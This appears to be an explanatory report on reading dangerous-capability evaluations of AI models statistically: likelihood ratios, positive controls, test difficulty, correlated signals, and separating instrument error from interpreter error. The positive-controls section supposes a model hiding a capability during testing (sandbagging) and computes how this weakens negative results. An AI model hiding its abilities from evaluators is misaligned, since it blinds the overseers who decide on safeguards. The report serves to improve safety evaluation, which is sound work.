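ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

where *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one, here 0.5. For 520 requests, this crossing rate is 0.133%, or about 1 in 750. If the elevated rate is lower than that, one harmful answer is the stronger evidence. If it is higher, the clean result is.

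Above about twice the crossing rate, one harmful answer even counts in the model's favour. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers on average, and a model with a 0.5% rate would give two or three, so a single harmful answer is more likely to come from the second model. An evaluator who treated any failure as evidence for the elevated rate would therefore move their belief in the wrong direction.

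Kaur assumes in her figures that the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate. If the elevated rate were 0.1% and the acceptable rate a tenth of that, a single harmful answer would raise the probability that the rate is elevated from 20% to 61%, instead of 28%. A clean result would still lower it only to about 14%. So her conclusion that a clean result is weak evidence about rare behaviour holds up well, but how far a single failure should move belief depends heavily on the rates being compared.

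The calculation also assumes roughly independent trials, and Kaur assumes the harm rates because few published measurements exist. She acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. Its basic result about zero events dates from 1983. A clean result applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another benchmark to 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

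All of this concerns how often a model does something. A single success can be enough to prove that the model can do it, unless the success came from an error in the test. If such errors occur 5% of the time, a confirmed success has a likelihood ratio of up to 20. Kaur warns against comparing this ratio with the 0.77 in the table because they concern different questions.

### Measuring the gap between detection rates

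Instead of running a benchmark with fixed questions, an evaluator might hire an expert to spend a week trying to draw out a capability. Kaur extends the calculation to any evaluation procedure using two numbers. Sensitivity is the chance that the procedure detects the problem in a dangerous model, and 1 minus specificity is the chance that it reports the same problem in an acceptable model. Several of her invented examples, again starting from a 20% prior, show why both numbers matter.

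| Chance of detection in a dangerous model | Chance of detection in an acceptable model | Probability after one failure to detect |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3% |
| 90% | 85% | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |

The sensitivity is the same in every row, but the result in the last row is worthless. A skilled attacker who can get a harmful answer from nearly any model learns little from failing once. The attack success rate on dangerous models therefore isn't enough to judge how reassuring a failed attack is.

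One run of the procedure in the top row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark requests at an elevated rate of 0.1%. This comparison is easy to abuse by counting each message as a separate run. If an expert sends 100 messages and chooses each one after reading the last reply, that is one run. A second run has to start from scratch, preferably with a different person who doesn't know what the first one tried.

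#### Positive controls

To estimate sensitivity, evaluators need a positive control, a model they know has the capability. They run the entire procedure on it repeatedly and count how often the capability is detected. If that happens in 17 of 20 runs, the estimated sensitivity is 85%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 97%. If specificity is 70%, a negative result on a new model would lower a 20% prior to between about 1% and 12%.

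Without this step, a negative result can be nearly impossible to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart observe that safety arguments often assume an AI system probably can't cause harm with a capability it didn't show in testing. That assumption is reasonable only if the tests would probably have revealed the capability. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, its failures alone could not show whether it was possible to break into the network with the tools provided. GPT-6.2 Astra later succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which showed that it was possible, so Astra can now serve as a positive control for that test. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures detect the capability in them.

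A control gives the right sensitivity only if a tested model with the capability would behave like the control. A model that was just capable enough to be dangerous might fail a test that Astra always passes. The tested model might also hide an ability that the control shows openly. Suppose the control gives a sensitivity of 85%, but there is a 30% chance that a new model with the capability would hide it and test positive only 30% of the time, the same rate as a model without it. The true sensitivity would be 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 30%, or about 69%. A negative result would then leave a 10% probability that the model has the capability, twice the 5% that the evaluators would report.

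Measuring specificity also requires a control, a model that lacks the capability. Such a model can be hard to identify, since proving that a capability is absent is often the purpose of the test. If evaluators can only put an upper limit on the false alarm rate, they can use that limit in the calculation to get a cautious estimate of how reassuring a negative result is.

### Easy tests and hard tests

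Passing an easy test is weak evidence of a dangerous capability, but failing one is strong evidence against it. With a hard test, passing is strong evidence and failing is weak evidence. Here are two invented tests, with the usual 20% prior.

| Test | Pass rate with the capability | Pass rate without it | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 70% | 26% | 1% |
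| Hard | 40% | 1% | 91% | 13% |

The easy test might be a set of multiple-choice questions about viruses. Almost any model that could guide someone through building a virus would pass, but so would many models that could only recall textbook facts. The hard test might be a trial in which beginners try to build a harmless virus with the model's help.

*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a 2024 essay, applies this reasoning to OpenAI's conclusion that its o1-preview model could not meaningfully help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI had not finished its laboratory study, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. The essay argues that such tests support OpenAI's conclusion only if they are clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails them.

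| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: find the mistakes in a laboratory protocol | Probably | No. It scored 81%, and experts with internet access scored about 79% |
| Gryphon: obscure practical knowledge about pathogens | Plausibly, but the questions are secret | Unclear. It scored 69%, and OpenAI gave no expert score |
| Cloning Scenarios: predict the results of complex DNA experiments | No | It scored 39%, against 60% for experts and 20% for guessing |

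None of the tests clearly met both conditions. The model did worst on Cloning Scenarios, which the organisation FutureHouse designed to measure help for professional biologists. Someone making a weapon might not need to solve problems that hard, so the low score was poor evidence that the model couldn't help a novice. It wasn't evidence of that ability either, so the results left the question open.

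#### Should evaluators build harder tests?

As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and evaluators no longer see the failures that were so informative. SecureBio tested one model before its release and found that it beat every other model the group had tested on the Virology Capabilities Test. A similar score from the next model would add little evidence, because we would expect any strong new model to score that well, whether or not it could help in a laboratory.

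If nobody has built a harder test by then, decision-makers may have a long list of exams that models have passed and still think the evidence is too weak to justify delaying a product. One way to avoid this is for developers and regulators to agree in advance on a result that would justify costly safeguards, and for evaluators to then build a test that could produce that result. For biological weapons, this might mean giving beginners some money and a basic laboratory, and asking them to make a harmless virus from start to finish, including buying the equipment. Half would have an AI model and the rest only the internet.

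There are good objections to relying on such a test. Beginners may be the wrong people to study, because many people have already spent a month in a biology laboratory and some would teach basic techniques for money. A model that can't replace hands-on training might therefore still provide what a dangerous group lacks. It is also unclear what pass mark to choose, since some people would find a 5% success rate alarming and others would want to see 50%. If people often succeeded both with a model and with only the internet, the test would reveal a serious danger but give little reason to restrict AI models.

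Hard tests are also slow and expensive, and their negative results can be weak evidence. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is the closest so far to this test, although it provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. So few participants finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The chance of a non-significant result was therefore 64% if AI doubled the odds, compared with about 95% if AI had no effect. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.67, which would lower the probability that AI doubles the odds from a prior of 20% to 14%.

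The counts are more informative than "not significant". Four successes with AI and five without it are about 0.4 times as likely if AI doubles the odds of success as if it has no effect, so they lower the same prior to about 10%. If the hypothesis were instead that AI triples the odds, they would lower it to about 4%.

Evaluators can use tests at several levels of difficulty. Easy tests can clear weak models with few resources, and evaluators can save the resource-intensive tests for models that pass the easy ones. This only works if the set of tests has no large gaps.

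### When the tests stop short of the danger

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, work out what happens when a set of tests has gaps. They put every model on a single scale of danger and order the tests by the level each can detect. They estimate a model's danger as the highest level at which any test gives a positive result. Since some tests may miss a danger they are meant to detect, this estimate is usually too low.

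How far it falls short depends on the detection rate, *k*, for each unit of the scale. If *k* is constant, the chance that every test covering the top *d* units of a model's ability misses is

e^(−kd)

Once the model is well above the bottom of the scale, the estimate is too low by about 1/k on average, where k is the detection rate per unit. That is half a unit when k is 2 and two units when k is 0.5.

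The next table applies the formula to a model at level 10. The last column starts from a 20% prior that the model is at level 10 and an 80% prior that it is below the threshold.

| Detection rate per unit | Danger threshold | Chance that no test detects the crossing | Probability of level 10 after no detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at all levels | 5 | 8% | 2% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 5 | 41% | 9% |
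| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 8 | 82% | 17% |

In the bottom row, the tests work reasonably well up to level 6 but very poorly around the threshold at level 8. A lack of detections above the threshold is therefore almost no evidence that the model is below it. Someone who looked only at how well the lower-level tests work could easily miss this.

Based on the model, Bova and colleagues also recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the level of current AI systems and tests near the threshold. Evaluators who test only near the current level can miss a sudden jump, and those who test only near the threshold can't see systems approaching it.

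Their numbers are invented, and they found it hard to estimate real detection rates. Published evaluations usually report the share of tasks a model completed, which doesn't measure how many dangerous models the tests would miss. Real dangers also don't fit neatly on one scale, since a model could be excellent at hacking and useless in a laboratory.

The model also assumes that tests never give false alarms. If they do, taking the highest positive result can make the estimate too high. Suppose evaluators run three tests above an AI system's true level, each with 70% specificity and independent errors. There is a 66% chance that at least one gives a false alarm, which would raise the estimate to that test's level. So the claim that the estimate is biased downwards holds only when evaluators confirm positive results carefully.

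### Combining several signals

If two signals make their errors independently, we can multiply their likelihood ratios. Two positive results from signals with 85% sensitivity and 70% specificity have a combined likelihood ratio of 2.83 × 2.83, or about 8. From a 20% prior, the probability rises to 41% after one positive result and to 67% after both. In the group of 100 models, 24 without the capability set off the first signal, but only about 7 of them would also set off the second.

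The signals often share a flaw. Two sets of questions might come from the same papers, which the model has memorised, or the same lenient AI judge might grade both. In the extreme case, the second signal repeats every error of the first, so all 24 false alarms would occur again and the second positive result would add no evidence. The table shows cases in between. Correlation here means how closely the two results agree among models that all have the capability, and among models that all lack it.

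| Correlation between the signals | Probability after two positive results |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 67% |
| 0.2 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 44% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 41% |

Negative results can also share a flaw. Google DeepMind used eleven tasks to test Gemini 2.5 Pro's situational awareness, meaning its knowledge of its own circumstances and its ability to use that knowledge. Barrett and colleagues noticed that nine of the eleven required the model to realise that it couldn't complete the task without changing a configuration file. A model that was aware of its situation but bad at using its tools could have failed all nine for the same reason.

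Suppose each independent failure halves the odds that the model has the capability. Eleven independent failures would divide the odds by 2,048. If the nine similar tasks count as one, there are only three independent failures, which divide the odds by 8. A 20% prior would fall to about 0.01% in the first case and about 3% in the second. The reviewers concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model didn't reliably show the behaviour in these tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the situational awareness that would matter in real use.

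Evaluators can check whether two signals share a flaw by running both on the same control models and seeing whether the signals tend to be wrong about the same ones. If that isn't possible, evaluators can at least choose signals that would fail for different reasons, such as an automated benchmark and a laboratory trial with people.

If two independent signals of this quality disagree, a 20% prior would fall to 13%, because the negative result is the stronger evidence. But disagreement may also be a reason to doubt that the tests measure the same thing. In a comment on *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, the creator of BioLP-bench, another test of biology protocols, compared its results with those of ProtocolQA. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores on ProtocolQA (53% and 48%), but GPT-4o scored more than twice as high on BioLP-bench (17% and 7%), and nobody knew why. Until the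 reason is known, multiplying likelihood ratios from the two tests would give a misleadingly precise answer.

### Where the prior comes from

In the running example, the prior is 20% because 20 of the 100 models have the capability. In practice, evaluators have to estimate the prior from sources such as earlier models' results, the computing power used in training, and expert opinion. If earlier models were much weaker than the new one, the share of them that had the capability will be too low a prior.

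Expert opinion can be badly wrong as well. When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, they assumed that 18.8% of people with only the internet and 40.4% of people with AI would finish the core tasks. A survey of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12.0% and 27.0%. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. A prior based on these forecasts would have been too high for both the success rates and the benefit of AI.

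The prior should exclude the result used to update it. Someone might think a model has a 41% chance of having a capability partly because it did well on a virology benchmark. If they then multiply the odds by the benchmark's likelihood ratio, they count the same score twice. This mistake is easy to make when the score is already public.

Evaluators with different priors can still agree on how strong a result is as evidence. The table shows how the same signal, with 85% sensitivity and 70% specificity, changes three different priors.

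| Prior | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 1% |
| 20% | 41% | 5% |
| 50% | 74% | 18% |

If a report gives only the final probability, a reader can't tell whether a high number comes from the test or from the evaluator's prior. Including the likelihood ratio lets readers update their own priors. The report can also give the prior at which the conclusion would change. For this signal, a positive result makes the capability more likely than not for anyone whose prior was above about 26%.

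People may disagree about the likelihood ratio too. Barrett and colleagues chose not to publish numerical ratios in their review because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests represented real use. They used labels such as "moderate confirmation" and "weak confirmation" instead. The two reviewers who assigned the labels found that doing so made them examine the evidence more carefully, but that the labels were not directly useful.

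Labels avoid false precision, but readers can't combine them with a prior. A range is often better if evaluators have some data. In the example with 17 detections in 20 positive-control runs, the likelihood ratio of a negative result is about 0.21, but could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.54. For a reader with a 50% prior, the probability that the model has the capability after a negative result could therefore be from 4% to 35%, before allowing for any chance that the model hides its ability.

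## How can instrument error be told apart from interpreter error?

When an evaluator wrongly reports that a model has a dangerous capability, the test may have produced a misleading signal, or the evaluator may have read too much into a weak one. The distinction matters because improving the test may not prevent misreadings, and even careful interpretation can't recover information that the test never captured. One way to separate the two errors is to compare the evaluator with a reader who makes no mistakes.

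### The ideal reader

An ideal reader knows the prior and the signal's error rates, and draws the best conclusion they allow. In the running example, the prior is 20% and the signal has 85% sensitivity and 70% specificity, so the ideal reader puts the probability of the capability at 41% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one. Much uncertainty remains, since out of 100 models, about 41 test positive and 24 of those lack the capability. Nobody who sees only this signal can do better on average, so the ideal reader's remaining error is instrument error. Any further error by a real reader is interpreter error.

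The Brier score measures both. It is the average squared difference between the probability a reader gave and the truth, which counts as 1 if the capability is present and 0 if it is absent. Lower scores are better. A reader who says 85% scores 0.15² = 0.0225 if the model has the capability and 0.85² = 0.7225 if it doesn't. (Some researchers sum the squared differences for both outcomes, as *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) does, which doubles every score.) Here are the scores of four readers across the 100 models in the example.

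| Reader | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| Ideal reader | 41% | 5% | 0.128 |
| Roughly right | 50% | 10% | 0.132 |
| Takes the signal at face value | 85% | 15% | 0.212 |

The face-value reader confuses the 85% chance of a positive result when the capability is present with the chance that the capability is present after a positive result. This reader would have done better to ignore the test. Of the 0.212 error, 0.128 comes from the instrument and 0.084 from the reader. The 0.084 is the average squared gap between this reader's probabilities and the ideal reader's, so small misreadings add very little to the error and large ones add a lot.

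Interpreter error also depends on the instrument. If the signal's specificity were 95%, the ideal reader would score 0.061 and the face-value reader 0.072. Taking the signal at face value would then worsen the score by only about 0.010, roughly an eighth as much as before. An evaluator with a good record on clear tests may therefore do badly on noisy ones.

The comparison also depends on what the interpreter could see. Someone who saw only the 30% accuracy on the HAL leaderboard, for example, couldn't have known that the grader had left about half of the conversations ungraded, so their mistake would be instrument error. If they also had the number of graded conversations and ignored it, part of the mistake would be theirs, because an ideal reader with the same information would have done better.

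#### Calibration

A reader is well calibrated if the things they call 40% likely prove true about 40% of the time. The face-value reader is badly calibrated, because only 41% of the models they call 85% likely to be dangerous have the capability. But good calibration isn't enough, because a reader can achieve it without using the signal. The reader who ignores the signal gives every model a 20% chance, which is perfectly calibrated because 20% of the models have the capability, but learns nothing about any particular model.

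Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, reviews several ways of splitting the Brier score to show this difference. One common version is

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is the score from always stating the overall rate, and discrimination is how much a reader improves on that score by separating the cases into groups with different true rates. The face-value reader's score is 0.160 − 0.032 + 0.084 = 0.212. The ideal reader has the same discrimination but no calibration error. The face-value reader therefore sorts the models as well as the signal allows and errs only in the probabilities assigned to them. Replacing every 85% with 41% and every 15% with 5% would give the ideal reader's score.

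Evaluators can test separately whether an interpreter uses the prior correctly. Raising the stated prior from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, from 1/4 to 4. If the evidence stays the same, an ideal interpreter's final odds also rise by a factor of 16. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran this check on language models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Models with only their initial training responded too little to the change in the prior, while most of the versions trained further as assistants responded too much.

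### Separating skill from caution

Evaluators often have to make a yes-or-no call instead of stating a probability. Two of them can then disagree because one is better at recognising capable models, or because one wants more evidence before raising an alarm. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that each model gives the evaluator some amount of evidence, that models with the capability give more of it on average, and that the evaluator raises an alarm when the evidence passes a cut-off. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

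d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the evaluator's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate is 1 minus their specificity. The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 10% becomes about −1.28. The result, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups of models as the evaluator perceives them, in units of the spread within each group. The criterion, c, is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the groups. It is positive for an evaluator who demands a lot of evidence and negative for one who raises alarms easily.

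| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 10% |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| c | −0.51 | +0.51 |
| Correct calls if 20% of models have the capability | 66% | 84% |
| Correct calls if 50% of models have the capability | 75% | 75% |

A and B are equally good at telling models that have the capability from models that don't, and differ only in how much evidence they require before raising an alarm. When few models have the capability, B looks much more accurate, but only because B seldom raises an alarm. Asking A to require more evidence might fix A's false alarms, but training A in hacking or virology wouldn't.

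We can also compare an interpreter's d′ with the instrument's. The signal in the running example has a d′ of about 1.56, and nobody who sees only its positive and negative results can exceed that. If an interpreter's d′ is well below 1.56, they are losing information the signal contains. If it is close to 1.56 and their calls are still unsatisfactory, they need a different cut-off or a better test.

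The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally among models with and without the capability, but it could vary more among those with it. If the spread among capable models were 1.25 times as large, A would be the better evaluator. A could raise its cut-off until only 10% of incapable models caused an alarm and still catch about 68% of the capable ones, against B's 60%. One yes-or-no call per model can't reveal a difference in spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that confidence ratings can, because each level of confidence works like a separate cut-off, so the ratings show how hits trade off against false alarms.

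d′ is also hard to estimate from small samples. An evaluator who catches all 20 capable models has a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. A common correction adds half a hit and one model to the counts, giving 20.5 out of 21, or about 98%. The resulting d′ is finite but depends heavily on the correction, so a very high value from a small study doesn't mean much.

### A crossed study

In a crossed study, several interpreters read the same test records, including repeated runs on the same models. Suppose evaluators run the same test five times on each of 20 models, half known to have the capability and half known to lack it. They remove the models' names and give all 100 records to six interpreters, who state for each record the probability that the model has the capability. Later, the interpreters read some of the records again without knowing that they are repeats.

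The table shows which comparison isolates which kind of error. The sizes are invented.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Typical size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One interpreter, different runs of the same model | Run-to-run noise | 15 |
| Different interpreters, same record | Disagreement between interpreters | 10 |
| One interpreter, same record twice | Inconsistency within an interpreter | 5 |
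| Average conclusion compared with the truth | Shared bias | 15 |

The first two comparisons also include inconsistency, because the same interpreter's answers to the same record would vary a little. Evaluators remove it by squaring the standard deviations to get variances, then subtracting the variance due to inconsistency. If different interpreters' answers to the same record have a variance of 125, and inconsistency accounts for 25, the remaining 100 is due to disagreement between interpreters, and its square root gives a disagreement of 10 points.

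The study needs each interpreter to read each record more than once. Otherwise, evaluators can't tell random inconsistency from an interpreter's stable reaction to a particular record. Anand asked AI judges to score everything three times for this reason.

Repetition can also be misleading when the interpreter is an AI model. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. Its reliability was therefore 1.000, as it would have been however bad the scores were. The paper proposes varying the wording of the scoring instructions instead, because users must choose one wording and another may produce different scores. Using three wordings gave an informative but imprecise estimate of reliability.

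*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends running a small crossed pilot and using its results to plan the main study. With the invented sizes above, one interpreter reading one run would have a typical random error of about 19 points. The error would fall to 12 points if that person read five runs, to 16 if five people read the same run, and to 8 if five people each read the same five runs. The shared bias would stay at 15 points in every case.

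Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a crossed study of this kind with AI models as the interpreters, although the task had nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each of the 19 tasks had one correct recommendation and one that broke a requirement, and the models judged every version three times. The study also varied how thoroughly the recommender claimed to have checked its work. As these claims became more elaborate, the models' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. They still caught nearly all the bad recommendations, but they became more suspicious of good ones, and false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. The models also differed in consistency. One changed its verdict across repeat judgments in about 17% of cases, and two others did so in only about 1%.

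#### Why shared bias stays hidden

Each interpreter's conclusion is the correct one plus an error that all the interpreters share and an error of their own. Subtracting one interpreter's conclusion from another's cancels the shared error, so comparing interpreters can't reveal it, however many there are. For example, if the shared error adds 15 points to every conclusion, the interpreters agree exactly as closely as they would without it.

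Agreement among judges can make a bad measurement look trustworthy. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of testing an agent with a language model that plays the customer. If the model imitates some groups of people badly, the judges can agree perfectly about every conversation and still be wrong about how the agent would treat real customers from those groups.

Evaluators can measure the interpreters' shared bias in the crossed study because they know which models have the capability. Half of them do, so if the interpreters' average probability is 65%, they are 15 points too high as a group. The grader may have passed runs that should have failed, or the interpreters may all have believed an outdated figure for the test's specificity. To distinguish these causes, evaluators can correct the records by hand and ask a similar group to read them. If the bias disappears,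 it came from the instrument. Otherwise, evaluators should examine the interpreters or the information they were given about the test.

The known answers can also be wrong. A model thought to lack the capability may have it but need better prompts to show it, and the study would then count a correct alarm as a mistake. Evaluators can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting errors themselves, for example by altering a record so that the model appears to have solved a task it failed.

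### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed a more detailed account of how judgments go wrong, building on an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that people usually can't observe what they want to judge and see only cues, such as today's temperature when they want to predict tomorrow's weather. In a capability evaluation, the cues might be a benchmark score, the number of failed commands and an expert's impression of the transcript. Instrument error arises between the truth and the cues, and interpreter error arises between the cues and the judgment. Brunswik thought undependable cues were the more fundamental problem.

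In an early study of this kind from 1955, Kenneth Hammond compared ten clinical psychologists' estimates of 78 patients' IQs with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The psychologists based their estimates only on four measures from an inkblot test. The median correlation between the estimates and the IQ test scores was 0.47.

The lens model equation splits a correlation like this into parts. It fits one linear formula that predicts the truth from the cues and another that predicts the interpreter's judgments from the same cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write it as

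r = G × R_e × R_s + C × √[(1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²)]

Here r is the correlation between judgment and truth. R_e measures how well the cues predict the truth, so it describes the instrument. R_s measures how consistently the interpreter applies their own weighting of the cues, and G measures how well that weighting matches the best one. C reflects anything the two linear formulas leave out, such as a cue the researchers didn't record, and is often close to zero.

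The equation can distinguish between interpreters who seem equally good. Suppose R_e is 0.8 and C is zero. One evaluator has a G of 0.95 and an R_s of 0.6, and another has a G of 0.6 and an R_s of 0.95. Both evaluators' judgments correlate with the truth at 0.46. The evaluator with the low R_s knows which cues matter but weighs them differently from one day to the next, and would benefit from a checklist. The evaluator with the low G consistently trusts the wrong cues, perhaps by overweighting a model's confident tone, so a checklist of their own rules would preserve the mistake.

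Karelaia and Hogarth combined results from 259 sets of judgments. On average, R_e was 0.79, R_s was 0.80, G was 0.81 and r was 0.55. An interpreter who used the cues perfectly could therefore have reached an r of about 0.79. A formula that applied each judge's own weights consistently would have reached 0.64, so consistency alone would have closed more than a third of the gap between 0.55 and 0.79.

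When the interpreter is an AI model, researchers can examine its internal states to tell whether it missed the relevant information or failed to use it. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the internal states of language models that were judging whether a human or an AI had written a text. The classifiers separated human from AI writing well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. The models had the information but failed to use it, so making the texts easier to tell apart would have been the wrong remedy.

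### The bias-information-noise model

The lens model requires a list of the cues, which evaluators may not have if an expert has spent a week talking to an AI system. The bias-information-noise (BIN) model, which Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) describe in *Bias, Information, Noise*, requires only the probabilities people gave and the outcomes. They illustrate it with someone predicting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. The table adds each forecaster's Brier score.

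| What the forecaster does | Forecasts | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the tosses | Always 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0% or 60% | 30% | 0.130 |
| Sees one real toss and one irrelevant toss, and thinks both count | 0% or 100% | 25% | 0.250 |

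The forecaster who sees the first toss has partial information. Their forecasts vary, but all the variation reflects something true about the outcome. Believing the coin favours heads adds bias, which pushes the average forecast above the true rate of 25%. Mistaking an irrelevant toss for a real one adds noise, which leaves the average correct but makes the forecasts vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In this example, the noise reduces accuracy far more than the bias does.

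For real forecasts, the model imagines a hidden number Z for each event, which is positive if the event happens. The forecaster's reading of the evidence is another number, R. Then

- bias = average of R − average of Z
- information = covariance of R and Z
- noise = variance of R − covariance of R and Z

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. Z has a variance of 1, so information ranges from 0 for a forecaster who knows nothing to 1 for one who knows everything.

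Bias and noise can't be estimated separately from one event, because a forecast that is too high might be a chance error by a noisy forecaster or the usual answer of a biased one. Even with many events, the model depends on the assumption that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. Forecasters who knew their readings were noisy would move their forecasts closer to the overall rate, which would make them look exactly like forecasters with less noise and less information.

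Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They estimated that removing all noise would cut ordinary forecasters' Brier scores by about half, and that removing bias or supplying the missing information would each cut them by about a quarter. A training course designed partly to reduce bias worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Knowing which kind of error is present also helps in choosing a remedy. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues report in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that averaging several people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, so a team whose members are all biased in the same way would gain little from it.

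The BIN model doesn't separate instrument error from interpreter error by itself. A forecaster may lack information because the test never captured it or because they overlooked it in the transcript. Their noise may come from their own inconsistency or from an unlucky test run. To separate the two with the model, evaluators could give two groups of interpreters the same records. Any difference in bias, information or noise between the groups would then have to come from the interpreters.

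*Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (1994) combines ideas from the lens model with the Brier score. Its components include the fidelity of the information system, which describes the instrument, and how reliably forecasters process information, which describes the interpreter. Splitting the error this finely requires many judgments with known answers.

### Why one correct call is weak evidence of skill

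Suppose a skilled evaluator is right 85% of the time and someone who guesses is right 50% of the time. One correct call is 1.7 times as likely from the skilled evaluator. If we initially thought skill and guessing were equally likely, one correct call raises the probability of skill only to 63%. It takes six correct calls in a row for the evidence to favour skill by more than 20 to 1.

The evidence is even weaker if most models lack the capability. When only 20% have it, someone who always says "no" is right 80% of the time. If we counted only whether each call was correct, an evaluator who is right 90% of the time would need 26 correct calls in a row to reach the same 20-to-1 standard against that person. A record of correct negative calls is therefore weak evidence of skill. A single correct alarm would show that the evaluator doesn't always say "no", though it might be a lucky guess.

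A worse reader can also outscore a better one on individual cases. If a model tests positive and has the capability, the face-value reader's estimate of 85% gets a Brier score of 0.02, while the ideal reader's estimate of 41% gets a worse score of 0.34. The face-value reader beats the ideal reader on 20 of the 100 models in the running example. A study would need about 95 models with known answers to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference between the two readers. Few evaluators could find that many, which is a good reason to use planted errors and records of easier tasks as well, though skill at reading those might not carry over to the most dangerous capabilities.

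### Where the separation breaks down

The separation assumes that the signal exists before anyone interprets it, but the people who interpret a test often chose its prompts, tools and budget. Someone who expects a model to be weak may put little effort into elicitation, get a negative result and then interpret that result perfectly. If this lowered the test's sensitivity from 85% to 50%, the ideal reader's Brier score would rise from 0.128 to 0.155, hardly better than ignoring the test. By the definitions above, the whole increase is instrument error, even though the interpreter's expectations caused it.

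Several teams can each design a test and then interpret the results of every team's test. Errors probably come from the instrument if all the teams misread the same test, and from the interpreter if one team misreads all the tests. This doesn't work when an expert chooses each question after reading the previous answer, because another expert would have asked different questions and received a different signal. In that case, evaluators can only measure the error rates of the whole procedure, by running it on control models.

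Instrument error and interpreter error are similarly hard to separate when the judge is an AI. In Laubrock's experiments, the models' yes-or-no answers often depended on the order of the options in the prompt. Part of an AI judge's apparent caution may therefore come from choices made by the person who wrote its prompt.

Instrument error also can't be told apart from interpreter error if the capability threshold is too vague for there to be a true answer about whether a model meets it. Suppose 12% of novices complete a dangerous procedure with a model's help and 6% without it. One evaluator might say the model provides meaningful help because it doubles the success rate. Another might disagree because nearly nine in ten people still fail. They believe the same things about the model, so no later discovery could show which of them misread the evidence, and nobody can calculate a Brier score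 for either one. Karelaia and Hogarth had to leave out studies that lacked data on the true answer, because the lens model equation can't be computed without it.

A crossed study could still show how often evaluators disagree about a vague threshold and whether each of them is consistent, but it couldn't measure their bias. If evaluators instead predict something measurable, such as the share of novices who would finish the procedure in a trial, their predictions can be scored. The developer or regulator who set the threshold still has to decide whether a given share, such as 12%, is too high.

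## How well do people and AI systems read these signals?

Most studies of how well people and AI systems interpret evidence have used tasks such as rating mental-health advice, reading X-rays or finding a behaviour that researchers planted in a model, rather than judging dangerous capability. The most direct evidence on judging dangerous capability comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which METR and Anthropic looked at the same survey and disagreed about how much it showed.

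### Do experts agree with one another?

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four AI models had given to invented users with mental-health problems. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight scales, such as the severity of potential harm and the amount of empathy. They used the same detailed rubric, spent 90 minutes beforehand practising and discussing their ratings, and didn't know which model had written each answer.

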